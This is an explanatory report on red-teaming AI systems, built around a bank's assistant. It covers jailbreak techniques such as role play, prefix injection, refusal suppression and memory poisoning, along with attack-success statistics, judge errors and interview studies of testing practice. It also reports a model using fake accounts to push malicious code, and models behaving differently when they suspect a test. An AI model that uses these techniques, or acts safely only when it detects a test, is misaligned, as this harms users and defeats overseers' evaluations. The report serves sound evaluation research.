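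The Tech Coalition recommends that companies agree in advance how to respond if a test unexpectedly produces illegal content they must report. The bank needs a similar plan for when the assistant shows a tester a real customer's account. Without one, the tester has to decide on the spot whether to save the evidence, delete it or call someone.

Ofcom describes several attack techniques that the bank could try. In role play, the tester asks the model to answer as a character, perhaps a branch manager with the authority to waive checks. The tester can also tell the model to begin its reply by agreeing (prefix injection) or forbid it to use phrases such as "I can't" (refusal suppression). With an interrupted context, the tester starts with an innocent request, then tells the model to ignore it and do something else. Models that withstand one technique often fail when a tester combines several.

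Because a model's replies vary, OWASP recommends repeating prompts, changing their wording slightly and continuing the conversation over several turns. If the assistant accepts images, testers should make the same request both in text and in a picture, since a filter for typed messages might miss an instruction on a photographed invoice.

An assistant that can move money needs further tests. OWASP lists twelve kinds of attack on agents, and several fit the bank directly:

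- A tester may try to make the assistant use powers that its customer doesn't have.
- A tester may try to complete a large transfer without involving the employee who should approve it.
- A tester may corrupt the help pages so that the assistant gives out a fraudster's telephone number.
- A tester may check whether the assistant can act without leaving a record of who asked for what.

The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* adds attacks that persist in an agent's memory or pass from one agent to another. If the assistant remembers a customer's preferences, an attacker who briefly has access to the account could plant a false "usual" payee for the assistant to use later.

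Testers should examine the bank's staff and procedures too. OWASP suggests looking for people who trust an AI system too readily and for decisions that lack human oversight. An employee who approves forty transfers an hour based on the assistant's summaries may be a weak safeguard, even if the software works well.

People can carry out only a limited number of these attacks by hand. Microsoft's red team, which has tested more than 100 generative AI products, built PyRIT after fully manual testing became impractical. In a fictional example from Ofcom, testers checking a chatbot for content that promotes eating disorders write the first prompts themselves, then have a language model produce variations until they have 10,000. According to the Tech Coalition, experts working by hand are better at finding new ways to attack a model, while automated tests cover more cases and provide better figures.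 OWASP cautions that automated tools vary widely in how accurately they identify successful attacks, so people still need to check the results.

### Recording and rating the results

OpenAI usually asks its testers to record each finding in a set format. They save the prompt and reply, or the whole conversation, then note the type of risk, how serious it is and how they decided on the rating. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that these records will need more detail as models use other systems and tools. A transcript is already not enough for the bank, because the assistant might claim to have made a payment that never happened, or make one without mentioning it. OWASP recommends checking that every action can be traced to the input that caused it, so the bank would need to keep the payment system's logs alongside the conversation.

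Counting only successes and failures can also mislead. Ofcom describes a five-point scale from ActiveFence, a company that red-teams language models. The scale separates refusals from replies that fail to recognize the request or make no sense. None of these replies does harm, but a model that misunderstood a dangerous request might comply once its abilities improve. If the assistant fails to pay a fraudster only because it misread the account number, the bank shouldn't count that as a successful defense.

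OWASP offers four severity levels. Critical findings need immediate attention, high ones a rapid response and medium ones a planned repair, while low ones go on a list for later. OWASP expects each organization to define the levels for itself. This is reasonable, since a wrong answer does more damage at a bank than on a gaming site, but it also lets the bank rate flaws by the damage to itself. The bank could then give a low rating to a fault that sends one pensioner's rent to the wrong account, even though the pensioner would be badly harmed.

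One expert told Ofcom that firms are less likely to act on a flaw that appears only after a long exchange, for example more than 20 turns, because ordinary users don't behave that way. This makes some sense for a chatbot that might say something rude, but it is poor reasoning for the bank, because a thief will spend hours on an attack that empties an account.

Some findings will have no obvious rating because the bank has no rule about them. For example, testers might find that the assistant encourages customers who are short of money to take out a loan. After a campaign, OpenAI's staff check whether existing policies cover each example, and if not, they decide whether to write a new policy or change the behavior they want from the model. Ahmad and colleagues accept that outside testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable, but in their account the company decides. An outside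 expert can therefore report the loan advice but can't make the bank treat it as a flaw.

### Repair, retest and report

Finding a flaw reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. Experts told Ofcom that firms can find it difficult to add safeguards, and that some skip this step because they are eager to release a product. The usual remedies are to retrain the model or to filter its inputs and outputs. The bank may be unable to retrain a model it licenses, and a filter for suspicious wording will miss some phrasings. The bank could protect customers better by changing the payments system to require confirmation outside the chat before any transfer to a new payee, so that a manipulated assistant could not send the money on its own.

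Under OWASP's guidance, the red team reports the flaws, the company's risk managers decide how to handle them, and other staff usually make the repairs. Feffer and colleagues would have the bank name the person in charge of each repair and explain how it will measure whether the repair worked.

Retesting is one of the clearest differences between the guides. The last two of the 11 activities OWASP lists for an exercise are a retest after the repairs and a report on that retest. Ofcom's four stages end with acting on the results, although it separately recommends a new assessment after every major change to the model. Ofcom also gives an example from 2023 that shows why retesting matters. OpenAI and Google had reportedly strengthened the safeguards on their chatbots, but when NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested the chatbots again five months later, they produced false narratives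 as often as before.

Ahmad and colleagues reduce the work of retesting by turning testers' discoveries into automated evaluations. After experts found gaps in the image generator DALL·E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like theirs. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the system refused such requests or rewrote them acceptably before it made an image. The bank could run a similar set of prompts every time the developer updates the model, but it would still need people to look for new attacks.

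OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page lists a newer GenAI Red Teaming Manual with eight phases, which was open for public comment in July 2026. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, testers should pair each confirmed attack with a means of detecting it, add the attack to the software's routine tests, and give the means of detection to the blue team. NeuralTrust has an interest in the manual's success, since it sells protection for AI systems and one of its attack techniques appears in the appendix. The advice is still sensible for a bank, because a fraud team that knows what an attack looks like can stop one that the assistant misses.

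The exercise ends with a report. In Ofcom's fictional example, the testers discuss their findings with senior management, and the company then sends a report to the model's developer and to groups that support people with eating disorders. The bank would send its report to its own model's developer and to organizations that help victims of fraud. The Tech Coalition insists that such reports should cover how the testing was done as well as the number of failures. In its example, a test produces 500 harmful outputs, which is half of 1,000 attempts but only 0.005% of 10 million. A rise in failures may also mean that testers have become better at finding them. This argument benefits the Tech Coalition's members, but it is correct, and it applies equally to a company that boasts of a low number.

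### What the guides leave open

None of the five guides tells the bank how much testing is enough. Ofcom comes closest to describing the effort involved, estimating that its fictional exercise would take 12 people a total of 143 working days, including 55 for running the attacks and 43 for preparation. The estimate covers a first exercise on one type of harm and doesn't include repairs or a retest. Ofcom offers it only as an indication of scale.

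To do that, the bank needs a pass mark. OWASP suggests that a single successful attack may indicate a vulnerability, and gives the example of flagging a prompt that works after 15 attempts. It promises guidance on thresholds in a future version. Ofcom recommends that firms set a threshold above which they would call a model unsafe, and Feffer and colleagues want the acceptable risk stated before the exercise begins. One threshold is unlikely to suit every system, since a bank might tolerate one rude reply in 10,000 conversations but not one unauthorized transfer. The timing also matters, because a bank that chooses its threshold after seeing the results can always choose one it has met. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that red-teaming needs "externally specified thresholds", even though their own employer would have to meet them. They don't propose who should set the thresholds or at what level.

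The guides are just as vague about who can stop the launch. Ofcom advises firms to keep the option of canceling a release, or limiting it to a few trusted users, when safeguards can't make a model safe enough. OWASP wants critical findings to reach senior management quickly. Neither names a person who must block an unsafe release, and none of the five guides gives the red team a veto. At the bank, the executive who hears that the assistant is vulnerable to theft may be the same one who promised the board a launch date. Feffer and colleagues ask what "mechanisms of accountability" apply to repairs, but the bank has to answer that question itself.

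Ofcom, the regulator, asks for the most disclosure. It wants firms to share results as widely as possible and to document their methods so that others can learn from them or repeat the tests. Ahmad and colleagues list things a developer might choose to disclose, including which versions it tested, the testers' backgrounds, and selected examples that influenced its decisions. The developer can therefore leave out flaws it decided not to fix. OWASP concentrates on reports to the people who run and repair the system, so the bank could follow its guide closely without telling customers anything. Feffer and colleagues would let the bank withhold details if it justified doing so, which suits a working attack on a payments system better than full disclosure or silence.

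The advice is least developed on how to test an agent without letting it touch real systems. OWASP recommends a test environment that closely resembles the real one. Its rules of engagement include permissions, emergency procedures and a way to reverse changes, but only as headings for each organization to fill in. A copy of the bank's systems with invented customers protects real accounts, but it may lack the fraud monitoring and the connections to other banks that determine whether a theft would succeed. A more realistic copy is also more likely to contain a live connection that someone has left in it. Before the first attack, the bank would have to establish for itself whether the test assistant can reach the real payment network, whose passwords it holds, and who will disconnect it if money starts to move.

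## What can a red-team result prove?

If a tester gets a bank's AI assistant to send money to a stranger, and the transfer appears in the payment log, the assistant has a flaw, even if it refused in thousands of other conversations. A failed attack proves much less, since the next one may succeed. Before launch, the bank has to work out how much a long run of failed attacks proves.

### What a clean result rules out

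Suppose testers make 3,000 independent attempts to make an assistant fail, and none succeeds. If the assistant's true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of this result would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. A higher rate would make it even less likely, so the testers can put a 95% upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives roughly the same bound, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. At a million similar requests a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean about 1,000 failures daily. The true number may be far lower, but the test can't rule out 1,000.

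The attempts must also be independent, but red-teamers often write many versions of a few ideas. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies a standard correction, dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of similar prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With families of ten and a modest correlation of 0.1, the bank's 3,000 attempts count as about 1,580 independent ones, and the upper bound nearly doubles to 0.19%.

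The estimate of 1,000 failures a day also assumes that test requests resemble real ones, but adversarial testers deliberately write requests that don't. The estimate may be much too high, because most customers never hide instructions in a payment reference, or too low, if thieves discover and share a trick that the testers missed. Kaur compared two widely used sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. On a standard measure of textual similarity, the attack prompts scored about 0.18 against one another and less than 0.06 against the real requests. This comparison covers only ordinary use. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so outsiders can't check how closely the tests resemble them.

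Kaur nevertheless argues that clean results have some value. An unsafe model that fails once in 100 requests has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 independent prompts without a failure. If it fails once in 10,000, testers need almost 30,000 prompts for the same assurance, and the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100. A bank can therefore learn a good deal about common faults from a clean result, but very little about rare, disastrous ones.

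One failure proves that a model has a flaw, but the flaw may be uncommon. A model that fails 1% of the time will average about five failures in 520 prompts, so a single failure in that many suggests a lower rate.

Skilled attackers adapt each prompt to the last reply, so their prompts need to be counted differently. Kaur treats an expert's hundred connected prompts as one trial. One trial can still be strong evidence. Suppose a team breaks into 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. Its failure to break into the bank's assistant is then nine times as likely if the assistant is acceptable as if it is unsafe. A fixed set of prompts might need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence. But if the team breaks into 85% of acceptable systems instead of 10%, its failure is only one and a half times as likely with an acceptable system as with an unsafe one.

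Kaur made up these percentages to illustrate the point. To estimate the real ones, a company would have to run the same attack on a system it knows to be unsafe (a positive control) and on one it considers acceptable. CSET suggests a simple version of this, testing a model with and without its guardrails. According to Kaur, developers often build models suitable for comparison but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them.

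### Tries and goals

Red-teamers usually summarize their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a person or program judges to have produced the unwanted behavior. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many tries count as one attempt. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A red team could truthfully report 1% if it counted each try separately, or 63% if it counted each set of 100 tries as one attempt. The higher figure is closer to what an attacker who keeps trying could achieve.

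Published research sometimes compares success rates that were measured differently. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reexamined a study that reported 89% success for a new attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for an established one. The researchers had collected 392 responses to each harmful request for the new attack and judged the most promising one, but they judged only a single response for the established attack. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, compare this to a drug trial that reports two-year survival for one group and three-year survival for the other.

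They also tried sending the same harmful requests repeatedly, without disguise. With 50 tries per request and the model's randomness turned up, this worked on 83% of requests to another Llama 2 model. The best of 17 jailbreaking methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of a sophisticated attack's apparent success may come from repetition.

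A reader can't simply convert one kind of rate into the other. The 63% in the bank's example holds only if every request has the same 1% chance of working. If one request in 100 always works and the other 99 never do, the average is still 1%, but retrying doesn't make any more of the requests work. A company therefore has to report how many times it tried each request and how the successes were spread among requests.

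### The judge's mistakes

Someone also has to decide which replies count as failures. In large tests this judge is usually a program, and its errors matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose the bank's testers make 10,000 attempts and the true failure rate is 2%, so there are 200 harmful replies and 9,800 harmless ones. The judge misses 10% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones. It therefore catches 180 real failures and adds 294 false alarms, and the bank reports a rate of 4.7%, more than double the truth. In general:

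reported rate = (share of failures caught × true rate) + (share of harmless replies flagged × (1 − true rate))

With this judge, even a perfectly safe assistant would have a reported failure rate of 3%. If the bank publishes both of the judge's error rates, a reader can calculate the true rate of 2% from the reported 4.7%. Without them, the reader can't tell that most of the reported failures were safe responses the judge wrongly flagged.

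A judge can also make different mistakes on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge assesses about 80% of each system's replies correctly. But it tends to flag too many replies from one system and miss too many failures from the other, so the first appears to fail 60% of the time and the second 46%. In a real case they cite, Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, had a distinctive way of responding safely that two judges often mistook for harmful output. The judges rarely made this mistake with other models.

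Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, measured how much an attack's success rate depends on the judge. They had eight automated judges score 1,040 responses that two Llama models had given to the same kind of attack. The success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. The first author labeled every response by hand and found rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, a difference too small to call either model weaker.

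Two of the judges gave opposite results on which model was weaker. One gave Llama 2 a higher attack success rate than Llama 3 (4.4% against 1.9%), mainly because it missed fake news and fake reviews from Llama 3. With the other judge, Llama 3 had the higher rate (7.7% against 3.5%), largely because the judge flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. Only the second gap was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, and it came mostly from the judge's errors. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a single person's labels are an imperfect standard too, but a refusal to explain bomb-making is clearly not a successful attack.

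Some disagreements between judges are about what counts as harm. Asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it for violence, while two others treated it as parody. The story was roughly what the user asked for but was unlikely to deceive anyone, so it counts as a successful attack if a judge looks only for refusals, but not if the judge looks for plausible harm. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none.

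### Comparing systems and versions

Even a poor judge can detect a large difference. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, disabling a model's internal refusal mechanism worked better than adding odd text to a prompt by at least 58 percentage points, whichever of the eight judges scored the results. A company that advertises a drop in its failure rate from 5% to 4% needs much better evidence. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench, a popular set of 520 attack prompts, the chance is about 23%.

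A red-team result also depends on which requests are used. Alvarado Garcia and Oguine's interviews with people who build datasets of attack prompts showed that these datasets define what counts as harm, and some of the definitions are odd. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one widely cited set of 160 "harmful" requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of ten requests about political activities, they judged that complying with only one would clearly break OpenAI's rules. A system that gives useful answers to such harmless requests gets a worse score.

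Raw counts are even more misleading. The bank's testers might find 50 harmful replies in 1,000 attempts, then 80 in 2,000 attempts after the bank repairs some of the flaws. The assistant would be safer, since its failure rate would have fallen from 5% to 4%, but a headline about the increase from 50 to 80 would suggest the opposite. This is why the Tech Coalition warns against comparing failure counts from tests that differ.

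Dividing by the number of attempts solves the problem only if the new attempts are no harder than the old ones. The bank can find out whether the assistant has improved by running the original 1,000 attempts on the repaired version. But engineers may have blocked only the wordings they had seen, so Kaur also wants results for reworded requests and unfamiliar kinds of attack.

Some testers measure effort instead. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes how long red-teamers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) took to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. The time rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. For a bank, hours of expert work may be more informative than a percentage, because they indicate how much effort a thief would need. But the figure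 depends on the testers' skill, and it falls once somebody publishes the method.

These objections don't apply to using red-teaming to search for flaws. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize the use of success rates to rank systems or attacks, and they value exercises that produce examples of unexpected behavior without measuring anything.

### When a model suspects a test

A test result is a guide to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both, which became harder to assume in 2026. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test.

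A model that considers the possibility of a test may still behave as usual, so it is more telling when its awareness of a test is linked to a concrete choice. According to its system card, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity and an automated judge, which found this link in 43% of the transcripts from an audit of Mythos 5.2. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

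Other models mention tests much less. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), none of the six models with publicly available weights showed signs of being aware of a test in more than about 6% of its answers on one benchmark. However, a model's written reasoning may not show what it has detected. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

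Some evidence suggests that recognizing a test makes models look safer. Earlier studies had found that models refuse more harmful requests when they mention that they may be in a test. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) located the neurons most active when a model voices this suspicion and held them at their ordinary level. QwQ-32B, the model they studied most closely, almost stopped voicing the suspicion, and it refused less often. But refusals also fell in answers where the model had never mentioned a test, and the written suspicion accounted for only 4–10% of the drop. About half of the drop occurred because the same neurons contribute directly to refusal, so the experiment doesn't show exactly how much safer a model acts because it recognizes a test. It does suggest that testers can't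 correct their results by discarding the transcripts in which a model mentions a test.

A model that recognizes when it is being tested could make a clean result very misleading. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time in real use, but recognizes nine tests in ten and never fails when it does. Testers will measure a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the real rate, and more attempts will only make them more confident in the wrong number. The clean replies may also not be independent evidence of safety. If the model adopts one cautious policy whenever it detects a test, 3,000 clean replies may all reflect that policy.

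This uncertainty has already led to a dispute between Anthropic and AISI, a government tester. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about whether the reason was improved training or awareness of the test.

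A model's awareness of testing weakens a clean result much more than it weakens a failure. A developer might excuse a failure by arguing that the model misbehaved only because it thought nobody real was involved. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI investigators Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this excuse by recreating the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The investigators recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

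### What a report has to state

Missing details can make even precise figures hard to use. Anthropic reported that four of 328 test prompts produced a response from Claude 2 that was more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur estimates from these figures that the failure rate per prompt is between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic collected five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate how often a user would receive a harmful response. In a preliminary review of nine such documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and attempts.

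Kaur, Wan and colleagues, and Chouldechova and colleagues each recommend what to report. Together with the evidence on test awareness, their advice suggests that an outsider needs to know:

- which version of the system the testers attacked, with which safeguards, and what kind of attacker they imitated;
- where the test requests came from and how closely they resemble real use and real attacks;
- the exact number of failures and attempts, the number of tries allowed for each goal, and how many attempts were variations on one another;
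- the definition of a failure, the judge and any cutoff score, and how often the judge was wrong about each system on a sample that people had checked;
- how often the same attack succeeds against a system with a known flaw;
- what changed since the last test, and how the new version did on the old attacks;
- whether the model showed signs of recognizing the test, and how its behavior differed when it did.

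Most of this takes little work, because the company already has the information when the test ends. Checking the judge takes more, but AISI has done it for a program that detects cheating by models. It compared the program's verdicts with examples that people had identified and told readers to treat the resulting counts as lower bounds. For very rare and serious harms, Kaur thinks an honest company would say that no feasible number of clean tests can establish safety, and would name the other evidence it relies on.

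## How is red-teaming done inside companies?

Outsiders rarely see a company's red team at work, so much of what they know about its daily routine comes from interviews. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with those who do. Many described a red team that started late, had less power than the people whose work it was testing, and checked mainly for problems that a regulator might punish.

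The researchers found their interviewees through networks such as LinkedIn and WeChat, then asked them to suggest others. They used the first two interviews to refine their questions, so their counts cover only the other 15. Six of the 15 handled AI risks inside technology companies, and two worked for firms that organizations hire to attack their systems. Two had joined government projects, and five were university researchers. More than half of all the interviewees had less than a year's experience of red-teaming. Interviews with a group like this can show how testing goes wrong, but not how often it does in Chinese industry. The study also includes only the testers' side of each dispute, not their managers'.

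### Testing at the end

Eleven interviewees described red-teaming that began after developers had built the software, and four described tests just before public release. At that stage, developers can still add a filter for offensive words in an afternoon, but a flaw in the basic design may force them to rebuild the system and miss the launch.

A tester at an outsourcing firm recalled that on the fifth day of one exercise his boss "subtly hinted that we needed to let the blue team win", because this would avoid trouble later. Another outsourced tester's team made weather prediction software produce reports of invented disasters, and the leadership thought the more entertaining ones might promote the product on social media. But the team also got in through a back door and paused the sensors linked to the AI system. The flaw was in the system's architecture, and the defenders could not repair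 it. The leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop.

Ren and colleagues call this organizational resistance, meaning that people in the organization oppose or delay the changes a finding calls for. In these two cases, the organization could truthfully report that it had red-teamed the system, but managers had limited how much the testers could find and therefore how much anyone would have to fix.

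Both testers worked for outside firms, which may have increased the pressure, since a contractor that embarrasses its client may not get more work. Company employees described friction too. An engineer who tested an app for trying on clothes and makeup said it was a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. Her team's early results fell short of Apple's App Store requirements, which brought a lot of pressure. But the requirements presumably also gave her team's findings some weight, because the director couldn't overrule Apple.

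Red teams were also small and junior. In one government project, six junior testers faced a blue team of seventeen senior engineers. At a research institute, the red team consisted of four part-time interns. An intern who finds a fatal flaw has to convince senior colleagues that their own work is unsafe. In several organizations, the same people attacked the system and proposed the fixes. This saves money and can speed up the work, but it may lead testers to look for problems they already know how to solve.

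### Familiar attacks and banned words

Red teams can miss flaws even when nobody asks them to fail. One researcher told Ren and colleagues that testers who know how a model was trained tend to look for bugs where the training suggests they should be, and so fall into the developers' "defense trap". An outside expert who tested a government chatbot had a manager who told the team to be imaginative and skip any attack already documented online, because he assumed the engineers would have fixed it.

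The manager's advice was poor. Published attacks are easy to copy, so real attackers are likely to try them early, and a team can find out whether the engineers have blocked them only by running them. A team given instructions like this could follow every step of a procedure and still report no problems, because it had searched only where nobody expected to find much.

Ren and colleagues call this pattern organizational inertia, and they include cases in which experts stand in for users. For example, psychologists advised one company on an AI therapy app, but their questionnaires, which worked well in clinics, confused or annoyed people when a chatbot sent them. Few of the testers had any user research to draw on. When the interviewers asked whom they were protecting, one said teenagers and another said "only consumers" of a shopping platform. The evidence for inertia is weaker than for resistance,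 partly because the two people who described narrowed searches were a university researcher and an outside expert, not company staff.

The expert on the government chatbot also described testing against a literal checklist. His team received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor online opinion. The testers wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would reproduce any of them. At a large social media platform, four testers divided up a keyword list to check a system that writes comments under users' posts. They met to coordinate but discussed only the words assigned to them.

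A list of banned terms gives testers a clear definition of failure, which the published playbooks don't, so the test is easy to repeat and to show to an inspector. But a chatbot can give a teenager dangerous dieting advice without using any listed word, and it can use a listed word while refusing to discuss the subject. The terms also depend on what the compilers want to suppress. The expert's job was to identify "anti-ideology content", so the exercise served political control at least as much as users' safety.

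Ren and colleagues use the term "organizational mediocracy" for organizations that remove the worst harms and stop there. An engineer at an e-commerce company explained that her company put shareholders first because violations were common in the industry and regulators were unlikely to single it out. It would avoid being the least compliant company, she said, but "we'll aim to be the second least". She believed the safest company would have to sacrifice its customers' experience. If all competitors reason this way, each needs to be only slightly better than the worst, and the worst has little reason to improve.

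Other interviewees took more responsibility. The company behind the therapy app arranged for a human counselor to follow up when a user helping to test it showed signs of distress. Two university researchers said testers in their position often report findings directly to regulators, whereas the companies in the study mostly tried to avoid regulators' attention.

Ren and colleagues use the idea of decoupling, from organizational theory, to explain how a safety procedure becomes a formality. An organization may adopt a policy and not carry it out, or carry it out without achieving its purpose. Ordering a red team to stop is close to the first. Testing against a word list can be an example of the second, which is harder for an outsider to detect because the company has complete records of tests it actually ran.

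Better software could make up for some of the staff shortage. Eleven of the 15 interviewees had high hopes for automated red-teaming tools but didn't rely on the ones available, which they described as inaccurate, weak or unsuited to their needs. One tester, who needed large amounts of convincing misinformation to feed into a system, used ChatGPT to rewrite each good example in many versions. After his colleagues adopted the method, the red team began to lead the exercises instead of the blue team.

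This part of the study may already be out of date. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), which appeared six months later, presents an automated system intended to cut red-teaming from weeks to hours. Such a system might let six testers keep up with seventeen engineers, but it wouldn't help them if their boss sided with the engineers.

### Choosing what counts as harmful

Red teams that use ready-made attack prompts also depend on decisions made by other people. Alvarado Garcia and Oguine studied those decisions by interviewing 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets. They invited 76 people behind datasets they found on public websites. Those who accepted worked in eight countries, and all had a background in computer science. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the study is better evidence of how researchers make testing materials than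 of how companies test.

Ten of the interviewees reused existing datasets and usually kept their categories of harm, but they still made some choices themselves. One drew mostly illegal requests from AdvBench because he considered fake news about celebrities less serious. Another removed 100 prompts about copyright from HarmBench because he disagreed with its criteria for copyright violations. A team that built a dataset about social stigmas asked people for examples and read earlier papers, then kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States.

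Law and language made these judgments harder. A researcher working abroad couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. Another interviewee described a model's answers when asked whether long phone use would damage the user's eyesight. In English, the model said it inevitably would and added a sarcastic remark about going blind, while in Chinese it dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on. A dataset in only one of these languages would miss one of these two problematic answers.

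Some interviewees used software such as OpenAI's moderation tool and Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to pick out harmful prompts or replies, and so adopted the definitions of harm built into those programs. A company that tests its chatbot with the resulting dataset may therefore depend on judgments that none of its staff made or know about. The company might report that the chatbot passed without mentioning that a student had left a whole category of harm out of the dataset.

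Twenty of the 22 interviewees treated red-teaming as a search through an enormous number of possible prompts for ones that work. This encourages them to find more attacks faster, but gives them little reason to ask who would be harmed. Nineteen studied only single prompts and replies, although a model that refuses a direct question about making a bomb may answer it after a longer conversation. None had worked with experts outside computer science on red-teaming specifically. One interviewee thought such help was necessary because only a professional could judge whether a model's instructions for making poison gas are accurate.

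Companies are in some ways better placed to get this right. They know what their product is for and who uses it, and they can afford to hire specialists such as chemists. One academic lab in the study lost access to OpenAI's models because OpenAI banned it for generating the harmful content its tests required. But these advantages help only if a company's red team uses them, and the Chinese testers rarely had research on their own users.

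### The strain on testers

Red-teamers have to think up harmful material themselves, whereas content moderators look at material that other people have made. In the summer of 2023, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, surveyed 67 people who moderate content, label data or red-team AI systems for technology companies and their contractors. They also interviewed 22 such workers. Only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did any red-teaming. One worker had to read white supremacist blogs to learn how the bloggers use language. The researchers found that the better people were at making a model produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves.

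Some testers worked from a prepared list of prompts, and one found this reassuring because, as the tester put it, "I didn't come up with this". A fixed list narrows the test, but it also spares testers from inventing the abuse themselves, which managers should consider before they abandon checklists.

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that knowing the chatbot is a machine doesn't fully protect the person attacking it. They cite an experiment in which volunteers had to give a virtual student electric shocks for making mistakes. The volunteers showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The effect was weaker when they could communicate with her only by text, the condition closest to most red-teaming. The experiment therefore supports the argument but doesn't show how much red-teaming harms the people who do it.

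Researchers don't yet know how common lasting harm is. Among all the workers Zhang and colleagues surveyed, sleep was between fair and good on average, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. The red-teamers dealt with harmful content for a median of 15 hours a week, while most of those surveyed did so for 30 to 40 hours. In later workshops, 14 workers reviewed the findings. Moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own values, was among the problems they were least inclined to confirm. However, only one of the 14 identified as an AI tester, and that person was a volunteer.

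Everyone in the survey had access to professional support such as therapy, but only five of the nine red-teamers used it. One interviewee didn't feel affected enough to go. Another said that well-being sessions were "not for vendors", meaning the staff of outside contractors. Most of the organizations that Ren and colleagues heard about offered no formal support, and one Chinese tester said, "We have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health."

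Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that low use of a company's therapists doesn't mean its testers are fine, because workers may stay away when they fear for their jobs or feel pressure to meet targets. Confidentiality agreements can also stop them from complaining in public. The strain may affect the quality of the testing too. One worker told Zhang and colleagues that people who become hardened to harmful material can lose some of their judgment about it.

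Much of this work goes to people with little power to refuse it. According to Gillespie and colleagues, AI companies increasingly outsource red-teaming to vendors, often overseas, where the work is harder to trace and workers have less protection. *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, June 2026) describes a WIRED investigation which found that hundreds of contractors on a Meta project had posed as teenagers to test how ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI responded to conversations about suicide, drugs and sex.

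Workers who take small online tasks may not know what they are agreeing to. For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people in universities and companies who design tasks such as labeling violent content or provoking a chatbot. They found no shared standard for warning workers. Designers relied on their own sense of what was upsetting, and many worried that a warning would reduce the quality of the data. If the workers win the Schuster case, a US lawsuit over disturbing content in AI training work, the law firm Epstein Becker Green expects that companies may have to provide fuller warnings and better mental health support.

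Ren and colleagues also argue that women carry more of the burden. One interviewee said that men at her company originally checked AI-generated pornography. She said some of them complained that it affected their health and sex lives, and managers gradually gave the work to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. This is a serious allegation about one company, but it is weak evidence of a wider pattern because it comes mainly from one of only two women in the study.

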